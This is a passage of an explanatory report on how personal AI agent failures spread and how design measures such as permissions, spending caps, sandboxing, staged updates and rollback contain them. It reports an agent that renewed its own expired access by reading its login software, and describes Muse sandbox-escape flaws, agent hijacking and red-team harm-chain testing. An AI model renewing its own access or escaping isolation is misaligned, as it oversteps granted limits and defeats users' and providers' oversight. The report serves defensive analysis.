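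- **Cloud:** Faults at Amazon Web Services on October 20, 2025, and at Microsoft's Azure nine days later soon became visible to users of AI services, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).
- **Login:** An outage that began at Microsoft 365 on August 31, 2026, took almost three days to clear. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) reports that Microsoft's preliminary explanation was a problem with a login configuration that many of its services shared.
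- **Model:** The programming tool Cursor stopped working on September 3, 2026, because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had problems that day, according to Insider.gr.
- **Connector:** During a Microsoft outage on November 12, Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector returned errors for many email, calendar and search requests. OpenAI reported errors in its own connector, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* notes. The fault was in Microsoft's servers, so an Outlook user who switched from one company's agent to the other's would have gained nothing.

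Relying on several layers also makes an agent less available than any one of them. Suppose an agent needs four layers, each of which works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Each layer is down for about nine hours a year, but the agent is down for about 35.

A backup agent with four layers of its own would be down at the same time as the first for about eight minutes a year. If the two agents share one layer, such as the cloud, that rises to almost nine hours.

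### What Ookla's outage figures measure

A June 2026 analysis by the network-testing company Ookla covers 3.72 million US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. The reports date from January 1, 2025, to April 16, 2026, and concern ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services.

Ookla counted a major disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. A day on which two services passed the threshold counts twice. The four AI services together had six major disruption days in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

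Some of the increase may reflect Claude's growth. Advanced Television notes that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July, so the quiet months pulled its median down. Suppose a service gets 10 reports a day for 200 days, 50 a day for the next 100, and 600 a day for the last 171. Its median is 50, so all of the last 171 days count as major disruptions, even if the service had gained sixty times as many users and each of them had no more trouble than before.

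The threshold is harder to pass for ChatGPT, which was already popular when the period began. ChatGPT had only two major disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI app in the data, including December 2, 2025, with about 68,000 reports.

Reports are also a poor measure of downtime or harm. NoCode.tech's *User reported AI disruptions surged* notes that the data don't include uptime or the length of outages. A report might come from someone whose chat was slow to load or from someone who missed a legal deadline. If an agent fails while its user is asleep, there may be no report.

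Better evidence would include when each service failed, when it recovered and which others were down at the time. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues studied these patterns in eight AI services from three providers. Similar records for personal agents would show how long users went without service.

### Did every major AI service fail on September 3?

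News reports in September 2026 suggested that competing AI services had all failed together. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and states that the companies confirmed the outages. The incident records collected by Notebookcheck support only part of that account:

| Service | Official record for September 3 (UTC) |
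|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Incident from 12:37 to 12:56 |
| Several other Claude models | Incident from 13:26 to 16:16 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Incident from 14:58 to 16:55 |
| Grok | Incident logged |
| Gemini | No outage notice, though Downdetector received about 500 reports |

OpenAI's incident started 92 minutes after the start of Anthropic's, which lasted longer, and the two overlapped for 78 minutes. Insider.gr says reports of problems surged for all the services in the same minute. It suggests a fault in shared cloud hosting or internet routing, but cites no confirmation from any company. An anonymous blog post, 0dev's *Major AI Providers Experience Simultaneous Global Outages*, also says that people who couldn't use one service may have overloaded the others.

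The staggered start times fit that second explanation slightly better, since a shared fault would usually hit everyone at about the same time. But they fit coincidence just as well, and they may be imprecise because companies don't always log an incident as soon as it begins. The Microsoft login fault probably didn't cause the outages, because Microsoft recorded full recovery more than two and a half hours before Claude's first incident. The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's outages is well supported, but its cause is still unknown.

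### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

There is much better evidence about the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12 and 13, 2026. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause, according to Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook*. The outage is still a useful guide to what losing a widely used agent service might be like, because so many organisations depended on Microsoft's email.

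Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect that, under heavy load, stopped the gateway servers handling connections to Exchange Online, its email service, from responding. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination would not have caused a disruption without the defect. Its preliminary report had blamed the reduced capacity on an unrelated issue rather than maintenance.

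An update in July had introduced the defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. The months without trouble were therefore weak evidence that the update was safe.

To protect users, the system then sent traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which made the healthy ones more likely to fail too. If 100 servers share a load equally and 80 of them stop, each of the remaining 20 must handle five times as much. More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive in under two hours, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. El Cronista's account of the final report gives that figure for North America only. Barriers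 between groups of servers should have contained the problem, but they also failed.

Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back online. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install the fix, restart them again and gradually let users return. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and ended at 16:10 UTC on November 13. Microsoft declared the incident resolved about 12 hours later.

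### Who lost what, and for how long?

In Brazil, the courts' electronic filing systems kept working, but many lawyers couldn't log in. The Supreme Court's system emails each lawyer a code, and lawyers whose email was down weren't receiving theirs, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Pane da Microsoft* explains. The National Council of Justice suspended legal deadlines nationwide for November 12 and 13 and resumed them on November 16, according to TNOnline's *CNJ suspende prazos processuais em todo o país após falha da Microsoft*.

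Worcestershire County Council in England had the same problem with its online portals for adult and children's care. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that the council asked people with urgent referrals to phone instead. A dependency like this is easy to miss in advance because the portal itself can be working perfectly.

During the outage, England's NHS Supply Chain reported delays to incoming orders and to patient referral forms for home deliveries, but its warehouses and vehicles kept operating, according to *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion column in Eurasia Review. Suppliers could use a separate portal, and staff could phone customers. The outage had more serious effects elsewhere in the health service, where IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports cancelled operations and disrupted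 cancer referrals.

Some services stayed closed after Microsoft's services had returned. Life.ru's *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии* reported that Hamilton City Council in New Zealand switched off online bill payments and building applications but kept its counters open. According to Eurasia Review, the council left its online services off over the weekend and restored them one by one after checks, finishing by Monday afternoon. Microsoft's outage had ended in New Zealand early on Saturday, so residents waited more than two extra days.

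According to Eurasia Review, a provider can tell customers when its service is running again, but each customer has to work out which of its own transactions went through. A personal agent would face the same problem after an outage.

### A payment with no reply

Suppose the traveller's agent sends the payment for her new ticket, and the connection drops before the airline replies. The payment may never have arrived, or the airline may have taken the money and issued the ticket, but its reply got lost. The agent can't tell which happened, because it receives nothing in either case.

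A large outage could leave many agents not knowing whether an action they requested had succeeded. Suppose an outage interrupts 2 million tasks, and 3% of them are waiting for confirmation of an action. That makes 60,000 actions with an unknown result. If all of them had succeeded, agents that retried without checking would duplicate all 60,000.

If 40,000 of the 60,000 cases had succeeded, retrying everything would create 40,000 duplicates, and abandoning everything would leave 20,000 people without what they had asked for. Checking all 60,000 by hand at ten minutes each would take 10,000 hours, a week's work for 250 people.

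Idempotent requests solve much of this problem. An idempotent request has the same effect whether the agent sends it once or several times. For the ticket, it could work like this:

1. Before paying, the agent software creates a unique code for this purchase and saves it.
2. It sends the code to the airline with the payment request.
3. The airline processes the payment and stores the result under that code.
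4. If no reply arrives, the software sends the same request again with the same code.
5. If the airline already has a result for that code, it returns the result without charging again. Otherwise, it processes the payment for the first time.

If every company involved handled requests this way, the agents could safely retry all 60,000 actions. The 40,000 that had succeeded would not happen again, and the other 20,000 could go through.

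The method works only if the software reuses the original code. An agent that starts the whole task again might create a new code or choose a different flight, and the airline would treat either as a new purchase. The airline also has to keep the code until the retry arrives. Microsoft declared its outage resolved almost 36 hours after it began, so a company that deleted its codes after 24 hours could have mistaken a late retry for a new order.

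Permission can also expire, so Eurasia Review recommends checking that an earlier approval is still valid before acting on it. For example, a traveller who approved a ticket to get home by Friday noon may no longer want it on Saturday.

Ordinary emails offer no such protection, and delayed delivery can make matters worse. During the November outage, Microsoft extended the period for retrying message delivery from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages. But suppose an agent had emailed a restaurant on Thursday, received no answer and booked somewhere else on Friday. If the first email arrived on Saturday, the user could end up with two reservations.

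Reconciliation can catch some of these cases. It means comparing the agent's unfinished tasks with the other party's records before doing anything more. Eurasia Review gives the example of a hospital agent that orders supplies just before the connection fails. An employee phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck, but the agent's record still shows the order as awaiting confirmation. If the agent checks the supplier's records and the employee's note, it can close the task without ordering again.

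An agent should be more cautious when it finds no order in the other company's records, since the request may still be waiting in a queue. If it cannot find out whether the request is still pending, it should ask its user.

The two methods work well together. Suppose 54,000 of the 60,000 uncertain actions involve companies that accept idempotent requests, and reconciliation settles 95% of the other 6,000. That leaves 300 cases for people to investigate, which would take about 50 hours instead of 10,000.

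### Would switching to another provider help?

A backup agent is most useful for a new task, provided the user has already set it up and it doesn't depend on the layer that failed. If she looks for one during the outage, she will probably have to reconnect her accounts, grant permissions again and explain her preferences. She may not be able to sign up, because the new provider could send its confirmation code to an email address that isn't working.

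Switching in the middle of a task is riskier. The second agent has no record of the payment the first one sent, so it will create a new code and may buy a second ticket. Idempotent requests don't prevent this, because the airline treats requests with different codes as separate purchases. Even if the first payment never arrived, the first agent could come back online and try again after the second has bought a ticket.

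The user should therefore stop the first agent from spending money before she hands the task to the second. Eurasia Review argues that the control for doing this must keep working during an outage and should not rely on the agent's login service. If the only stop button is in an app that won't load, she may have to ask her bank to block the card.

A backup that works for one person may not work for everyone at once. Suppose one provider has 60% of all agent users and two competitors have 20% each, and each competitor can take on a quarter more users than usual. If the largest provider fails and all its users switch, the competitors have room for only one in six of them. To serve everyone, they would have to handle two and a half times their normal load.

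The competitors could protect their existing customers by turning new users away, so the failure need not spread as it did through Microsoft's gateways. But most people trying to switch would still have no agent. The failure could also affect products that run on another company's models. Cursor could use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it still failed on the day both had problems.

Another rush would follow when the failed provider came back. If agents resumed 2 million tasks within one minute, they would send about 33,000 requests a second, even at one request per task. Spreading the restarts over an hour would reduce that to about 560 a second.

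In November, many of the substitutes that worked were older methods. Worcestershire took urgent referrals by phone, and Hamilton residents could pay their bills in person. But these methods can become overloaded. In Orange County, California, people who couldn't apply for benefits online had to fill in paper forms, and New University's *Microsoft 365 outage halted social services in Orange County* (2026) reports that this caused a backlog at the Santa Ana office.

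For now, a traveller whose agent fails can still use the airline's website or phone its staff, even if she is out of practice.

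## Which design measures keep a failure small?

An airline's website and phone line help people after an agent has failed. Designers can also limit how much harm an agent does before anyone notices the failure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, but that the damage a failure could do grows as agents gain access to more things.

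For a fault that makes many agents repeat the same mistake, the damage depends on four quantities:

harm = agents affected × actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × harm per action

Suppose a bad update makes every agent on a service with 10 million users place a wrong $50 order twice an hour, and the provider takes six hours to stop it. These invented figures show what three design changes could save:

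| Change | Wrong orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 million | $6 billion |
| Each agent can place at most three orders a day | 30 million | $1.5 billion |
| The provider stops the fault after one hour | 20 million | $1 billion |
| Only 1% of users have the update | 1.2 million | $60 million |
| All three | 200,000 | $10 million |

The order limit makes no difference in the last row, because each agent places only two orders in the first hour. But if the alarm failed and the fault ran for six hours, the limit would hold the loss among that 1% of users to $15 million instead of $60 million.

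Each measure suits some failures better than others, and all of them cost something:

| Measure | Failure it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Misuse of access that the task doesn't need | More setting up, and tasks that stall when access runs out |
| Spending limits | Wrong or repeated purchases | Refusal of large purchases the user wants |
| Separation between users | A hijacked agent reaching other people's data | More computing, and less visibility for security staff |
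| Previews | Irreversible mistakes that the user can recognise | Interruptions and approval fatigue |
| Activity logs | Faults that would otherwise continue unnoticed | Another store of private information |
| Undo | Mistaken payments, bookings and edits | Uncertainty for sellers |
| Staged updates | Faults in a new version | Slower delivery of fixes |
| Rate limits | Fast repetition by one agent or many | Delays when demand is high for good reasons |

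Separation has the best evidence, because outside researchers have attacked it in a real product. The case for spending limits and rate limits is mostly arithmetic.

### Permissions, spending and previews

Users can limit a Muse permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. They can also grant read and write access separately. For example, a user can let Muse read her email without letting it send any (Meta, 2026).

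An expiry date on an agent's access is useful only if something outside the agent enforces it. Microsoft describes an agent whose access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, expired during a task. The agent could read the software that managed its logins, so it worked out how to renew its access and did so. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside that software would not have fixed the problem, and that the agent's code needed to run separately from it.

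A permission can also allow more than it seems to. Anthropic let one of its agents contact a single trusted web address, which the product needed to work. An outside report showed that an attacker could get the agent to send files to a different account at that address. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as approving everything an agent can do there.

OpenAI's Dots let users add custom rules to built-in ones, such as requiring explicit consent before a Dot changes a password. A custom rule can fit one person's worries better than Meta's general categories do. But it is a real limit only if separate software blocks the action, because the model might not follow a rule that it merely reads. People also have to write good rules, and in Yan's experiment the group with standing rules let through the most unrequested actions.

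Muse can pay with one of Stripe's single-use cards. This protects the user if a thief steals the number, but it doesn't stop a faulty agent from requesting another card for another purchase. Preventing repeated purchases requires a limit on total spending that counts store credit and every other way of paying. With a cap of $300 a day, an agent that kept buying the same $150 coat could buy only two a day. The cap would also block the stranded traveller's $400 ticket until she raised it.

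Personal spending caps may not be enough to keep a shared failure small. If 10 million users each had a $300 daily cap, one fault could still trigger $3 billion of spending in a day. A provider therefore also needs a limit on sudden rises in spending across the whole service.

A preview is the last check before an irreversible action. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation for such actions when people use its Muse Wonder models. Users can read only so many previews properly before approval fatigue sets in, so it helps to make most previews unnecessary. When Anthropic confined its programming agent to a sandbox, a restricted area where it could work freely, permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure mistakes, but it suggests that letting an agent take harmless actions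 freely within firm limits can save the user's attention for purchases and messages.

Anthropic also came to doubt previews that require expertise. A programmer can often judge a command that an agent wants to run, but an office worker usually can't, so the company relied on a fixed boundary for its general office product.

### How Muse separates its users

SiliconANGLE reports that Muse may need to connect to things such as email, calendars, finances, health apps and smart-home devices. A hijacked agent with that access could do a lot of harm to its user, and it would be far more dangerous if it could also reach other users' accounts.

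Meta's main defence is to run each user's agent on a separate virtual machine. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. It checks outgoing activity and can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

Muse can use a password without the model receiving it. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that a separate store holds the logins and that Sentinel inserts the real login as a request leaves the machine. A malicious web page therefore can't trick the model into revealing a password. The page might still trick Muse into using the account, so Sentinel also has to check what each request would do.

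All of this is Meta's description of its own design. Outside tests and press reports give a more mixed picture.

The most serious known flaw was in the boundary around the machines. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that it could have let a Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. According to Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*, Meta began urgently strengthening the boundary on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch. Engineers reduced the number of network destinations the machines could reach. Meta now offers up to $300,000 to anyone who reports a way from Muse into its internal systems.

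The flaw matters for systemic risk because every user's machine relies on the same kind of boundary. Separating the machines replaces one large target with millions of small ones, but they all share the software that separates them.

Other flaws threatened one user at a time. In September an outside researcher found a way into a user's virtual machine, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found*. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* reports that the user would first have had to ask Muse to open a malicious link and then choose "allow" on a security notice. Meta then made its notices more prominent, which helps only if people read them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reports that the security firm NebuSec got past some of Muse's inner safeguards in November, but its access stayed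 within one user's machine and Meta fixed the flaws.

Another flaw bypassed the cloud machine. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work at the US National Security Agency, found that the dictation feature in Muse's Mac app could expose the credential that controls the agent. Columbus reports that an attacker would have needed malicious software already running on the user's Mac. Wardle showed that such an attacker could use a hijacked Muse session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day. An attacker who controls the agent from the user's own computer has less need to attack the protections in Meta's cloud, which this flaw didn't defeat.

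These cases modestly support Meta's claim that one user's agent can't reach another's. Nobody has published a case of that happening since the launch. The pre-launch flaw and the Mac app show that the claim depends on a good deal of software besides the virtual machine. Similarly, at Anthropic, well-tested isolation software held up but a part the company had built itself failed. Meta's case is less reassuring about well-tested software, because Multiplayer.it traces some of Meta's problems to widely used Linux software.

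Isolation also has drawbacks. In an early version of Anthropic's office product, the agent itself ran inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no agent. Isolation also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Similarly, Columbus found no central view in Muse that would let an employer see which company accounts its staff have connected.

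Meta has announced a more private version in which only the user holds the key to her virtual machine, so Meta couldn't read its contents. That would protect her from a dishonest employee or a break-in at Meta. But it would probably also make it harder for Meta to search agents' memories for a fault spreading among them.

Isolation also does not stop contagion through email and shared documents. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points to agents that ran in separate sandboxes but left instructions for each other in a shared store of software.

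### How safe steps can add up to harm

Permissions and previews usually cover one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several, as with the two harmless-looking messages that together revealed to a buyer when a home would be empty.

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, searched for such combinations in a simulated world of 30 online services with 914 tools. Most of the researchers work at Meta. Their method had four stages:

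1. An AI model listed what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes, and what harm that change could contribute to.
2. It linked two tools whenever the first could supply something the second needs. Creating a document, for example, makes it possible to share one.
3. Starting from a type of harm, it worked backwards along these links to find a chain of tools, then wrote a situation and an ordinary user request that might lead an agent down the chain. The user never asked for the harm, and a safe way to complete the task always existed.
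4. An agent attempted the task, and AI judges decided whether harm had occurred. The results guided the search for new chains.

The map of links was necessary because nobody could test every combination. Checking each tool alone takes 914 tests, but there are more than 600 trillion possible sequences of five tools.

| Model behind the agent | Share of 250 scenarios that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% |
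| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% |
| Average | 19.2% |

Two earlier methods of searching for harmful sequences averaged 10.5% and 2.7%, so a provider using either would have found far fewer problems.

The researchers built the scenarios to lead to harm, and some included hazards such as prompt injection, so the 19.2% is not the chance that an ordinary errand goes wrong. They also ran each test only once and used an AI model to simulate the services. The results still show that an agent can cause harm through a series of ordinary steps while doing what its user asked, and that the choice of model makes a large difference.

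Permissions could depend on what the agent has already done. After it opens a medical file, for instance, Sentinel or a similar program could require approval for any message to a new recipient until the task ends. The user would get more prompts, some for messages unrelated to the file. A narrower option is to give the agent access to only the two or three services a task needs, since a chain can't pass through a service the agent can't reach.

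### One model behind every machine

Separate machines can't remove an error in the model they all use, such as a tendency to misread overnight arrival dates. Sentinel may also miss the error, because a wrong ticket within the user's budget looks just like a right one unless the check includes the date the user needs to arrive.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists shared weaknesses among the main ways groups of agents fail. Using several models can reduce this danger, but it can also make the average user worse off.

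Based on the X-AgentRed results, 7.6% of those scenarios would end in harm if a provider used only Claude Opus 4.8. If it spread its users evenly over all four models, 19.2% would, about two and a half times as many. Using all four would protect the provider against a failure at one model's developer, but three quarters of its users would have a less safe agent all the time.

The same trade-off appears in the earlier example based on Nagaraj and Lee's model, where adding a second, equally good model cut the harm in the worst cases from 0.75 to 0.66 units per agent. If agents on the second model instead cause twice as much harm through their own errors, the harm in the worst cases falls only to about 0.73, and the expected harm rises from 0.18 to about 0.26.

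Diversity also takes work, because the provider has to test every connector and safeguard with each model. It may make more sense to run one good model for most people and keep a second, fully tested one ready for standing tasks that can't wait, such as medicine reminders. The second model would not prevent a shared error but could shorten it.

### Releasing an update in stages

A provider can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing each update to a few users first. If a service with 10 million users starts with 1% of them, a fault found before the provider expands the release can reach at most 100,000 people.

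Obvious faults in a new version should appear quickly. If 100,000 users each delegate five tasks a day, the new version handles 500,000 tasks on its first day. If the old version had a serious failure in one task out of 10,000, the provider would expect about 50 such failures that day at the same rate. A new version that doubled the rate would cause about 100, far more than chance would explain if the failures were unrelated.

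An automatic halt acts on such a signal without waiting for a person. Software compares failures among people with the new version and people with the old one on the same day, so that a storm that disrupts both groups isn't mistaken for a fault in the update. If the gap is too large, the software returns everyone to the old version. False alarms can also halt a good update. If the software watches 20 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, a good update has an 18% chance of triggering a halt on its first day.

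A trial of this kind could miss several of the faults that matter most for personal agents. If an agent books an appointment for the wrong month, nobody reports the error until the patient turns up. A fault may also appear only under unusual conditions, as the Windows defect behind Microsoft's November outage did.

An improvement in the average can also hide a fault. The earlier update, which fixed 6,000 failing tasks but broke 4,000 others, would fix about 60 and break about 40 in a 1% trial. The overall failure rate would fall, so a halt based on that rate would not stop the release. To catch the fault, the provider would need to count newly broken tasks separately.

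Faults that depend on many agents acting together are harder still to detect in a small trial. If 1% of drivers' agents start to prefer the same road, no jam forms. A trial this small can also miss contagion. Suppose an update makes agents vulnerable to a self-spreading message that would have a reproduction number of 10 if every agent had the update. If only 1% of agents have it and contacts are random, the number is 0.1 and the outbreak quickly dies out. The trial would look safe, but an outbreak could start after the full release. Releasing the update to everyone in one town, or to whole families and workplaces, would be a better test because those agents exchange more messages with each other.

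Staging a security fix also leaves the other 99% of users exposed while the provider waits. Meta's repair of the Mac app was valuable because it took only one day. Providers therefore need a quicker route for urgent fixes, but that route can also deliver a bad update to everyone.

There is some evidence that providers introduce new models gradually, but less evidence that they do so for safety. Help Net Security reported in October that Meta planned to bring Muse Wonder to paying Muse subscribers first. Subscribers are probably heavier users than the public, so they may find faults sooner, but their experience may not predict what happens to free users. A provider's staged release also doesn't cover other companies' connectors. Anthropic warns that a connector running on someone else's servers can change at any time after a user approves it.

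### Slowing agents down

A rate limit gives people time to notice a fault. An agent limited to 20 emails an hour would need 100 hours to send a wrong invitation to 2,000 contacts, and an early recipient would probably point out the mistake before it finished.

Limits on individual agents miss some shared faults. If 100,000 agents each email the same small restaurant once, none of them has done anything unusual. The provider would also have to limit how many messages its whole service sends to one recipient. Idempotent requests help with repeated payments, but they don't stop a flood of separate, valid requests.

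A real emergency can look like a fault. When a storm cancels an evening's flights, thousands of agents suddenly start buying tickets, and a strict limit on their activity would hold them back just when their users most need help. A provider could reduce this problem by slowing payments and messages but not searches, and by letting users confirm urgent purchases themselves.

For bank deposits, a limit on how fast agents can move money would give a bank and its regulators hours instead of minutes to respond to a run. But the limit could also make customers nervous and help start a run, because those who know that withdrawals will slow down have a reason to withdraw their money earlier. This is conjecture, and so is the scenario of a run driven by agents.

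### Logs, undo and the secret that got out

Muse keeps a log of what it has done and what it plans to do. If someone reads the log, they can stop a fault sooner that the user would otherwise miss. But Anthropic points out that after malicious text has misled an agent, the log may show only a successful, permitted action.

A log is more useful if it separates the agent's actions from the user's. Meta (2026) gives agents that work on its own computer systems their own credentials, so records can show that an agent, not an employee, made a change. An airline or bank that sees only a customer's usual login has no such record.

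Once someone has found a mistake, the next step is to reverse it. In January 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems for doing this, called rollbacks. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and websites take down posts. A rollback system for agents would cover more kinds of action and give users a standard way to request a reversal. For example, a messaging company could withdraw a self-spreading message before more agents read it.

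Chan and colleagues acknowledge that easy reversal could make people careless. A developer who knows that a bank will cancel mistaken payments has less reason to prevent them, and a user has less reason to check. Shops would also find it harder to predict demand if agents' orders were often cancelled. Insurance with a deductible could give users a reason to stay careful, because they would bear part of the cost.

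Rollback cannot undo some harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of physical injury by a robot, and disclosing a secret is similar. A bank can cancel a payment by adding a second entry to its records, but deleting the original copy of a secret does not erase what other people have learned or copied.

Muse users could share a conversation by creating a web link, and researchers at the security firm Claroc found that outsiders could discover these links. They gathered 6,800 of them, according to Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*. The conversations included a small-business loan application and a bank fraud alert with some account details. Meta paused the feature, and a sample of the links stopped working. This keeps new readers out but can't undo the earlier exposure. The separate virtual machines didn't protect these conversations,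 because users had sent them out through a feature common to all users.

After an agent leaks a secret, making the secret worthless can limit the harm. A bank can replace a card number and a user can change a password, which is another reason to use one-time cards. But a medical history can't be replaced, and changing a home address means an expensive move. Measures to protect that kind of information need to work before the agent sends it.

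### Identifying agents and reporting incidents

Chan and colleagues also propose ways to trace a harmful action to its source. The first, identity binding, links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, since a trusted organisation could hold it and reveal it only when, say, a court needed it.

Certification would let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An agent ID would carry this information and identify the particular user's agent. If thousands of agents started making the same mistaken booking, an airline could use their IDs to see that they all came from one provider, and block those agents without blocking any others.

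An online service could also give agents a separate interface from the one people use. A bank could then see whether agents' transfers were rising together, and slow them without affecting customers who log in themselves. An agent could still pretend to be a person and use the ordinary interface, so the bank would also have to make the agents' interface more convenient or guard the ordinary one against agents.

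Incident reporting addresses the problem of the brother and sister whose agents came from different companies. Chan and colleagues propose a shared system that would collect reports from people and agents, filter out false ones and look for patterns. Two reports of a wrong reunion date would mean little, but 2,000 reports of agents repeating the same odd sentence would suggest that a problem was spreading between agents. Companies may hesitate to report embarrassing failures, so the researchers suggest confidential reporting like that used in aviation. Attackers could also flood the system with invented incidents.

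These designs have no measured results, and they differ in how much cooperation they need. Chan and colleagues observe that rollbacks and tools for supervising agents are useful even if few companies adopt them, whereas an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Acting alone, a provider can narrow its agents' permissions, separate its users and stage its updates, but it can't make a competitor share incident reports or an airline cancel a mistaken booking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise finds that the more freely organisations' agents deal with outsiders, the more their safety depends on shared rules and public infrastructure that no single company controls.

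## Who pays for failures, and who oversees the shared risk?

When nobody can reverse an agent's mistake, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose a Muse user in Ohio asks for a waterproof coat. The agent finds one on sale for $180 that the shop describes as water-resistant, shows her the total, and buys it after she taps "approve". The first heavy rain soaks through it, and the shop doesn't take returns on sale items.

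Nobody has cheated her, and the right amount went to the right shop. She could still try to recover her $180 from the shop, the payment company, the agent provider or the developer of the underlying model.

The shop has a good defence, because it sold the coat it described. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make the seller responsible for the quality of goods, returns and refunds, which would help the buyer if the shop had advertised the coat as waterproof. The shop's defence might be weaker if the mistake were more extreme. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations model law, which is binding only in countries that adopt it. Under that law, a user must honour what her automated system orders, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in a way she didn't intend. A shop might be expected to question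 an order for 40 identical coats, but not an order for one.

The payment company is Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses in the United States. Link considers refunds for agents' purchases if the buyer was charged twice, didn't authorise the charge, had already disconnected the agent, or never gave the required fingerprint or face approval. It pays at most $500, and only if the buyer asks within 120 days. If the buyer claims that the agent chose a different product from the one they wanted, Link won't review the claim and tells them to contact the agent's provider. These rules apply to agents in general and predate Muse.

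The provider's responsibility depends partly on where she lives. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority got Meta to promise "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). Meta also warns in those terms that Muse may not complete actions as intended, so a wrong coat wouldn't by itself prove that Meta broke its promise. The terms are harsher on Moltbook, the social network for agents that Meta bought. AI News' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports that users there agree that they alone are responsible for what their agents do.

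Meta also makes the model behind Muse. Many other agents run on a model from a separate company that has no contract with the user. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility is then hard to assign because the model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it. The company that builds the product may not know those weaknesses when it adapts the model, and the user knows what she wants but little about the model's weaknesses or how it was adapted. They argue that regulated firms should remain mainly responsible for the AI they use, but that the law should also hold their suppliers responsible according to what each knew and could have prevented.

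In practice the coat's buyer will probably bear the loss, because suing over $180 would cost more than she could win. If the same fault costs 10,000 people $180 each, they lose $1.8 million in total, but each person suing alone could still recover only $180.

### What Link's protection adds for Muse purchases

Meta and Stripe have partly filled this gap with insurance. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* sets these limits for eligible purchases through Muse:

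| Protection | Most it pays per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 |
| Returns without a fee | $250 |
| Price drops | $500 |
| Refund guarantee | $1,000 |

Only the refund guarantee is specific to Muse. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*, relaying Meta's description, calls it a return guarantee. It excludes damaged and faulty goods, so it seems meant for working items that the shop won't take back. If so, it might cover the coat.

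Link's refund guarantee wouldn't cover the $400 airline ticket in the earlier examples. Link's *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes tickets of any kind, along with perishable goods, professional services, software, second-hand items and delivery charges. These exclusions rule out much of what people might ask a personal agent to buy, including a weekly grocery order.

Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) names insurers from the AIG and CNA groups as the providers of this protection, with another company, Cover Genius, handling claims. Stripe owes the customer nothing if an insurer refuses to pay. Stripe can end the programme at any time, although purchases already covered generally stay covered for their set period. If the customer or Stripe closes her Link account, she loses protection for past purchases unless she has already filed a claim.

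The protections may not cover buyers outside the United States. According to Link's help page, they apply wherever Muse is available, but the legal terms, in force since September 8, restrict them to US residents.

### When is an agent's payment unauthorised?

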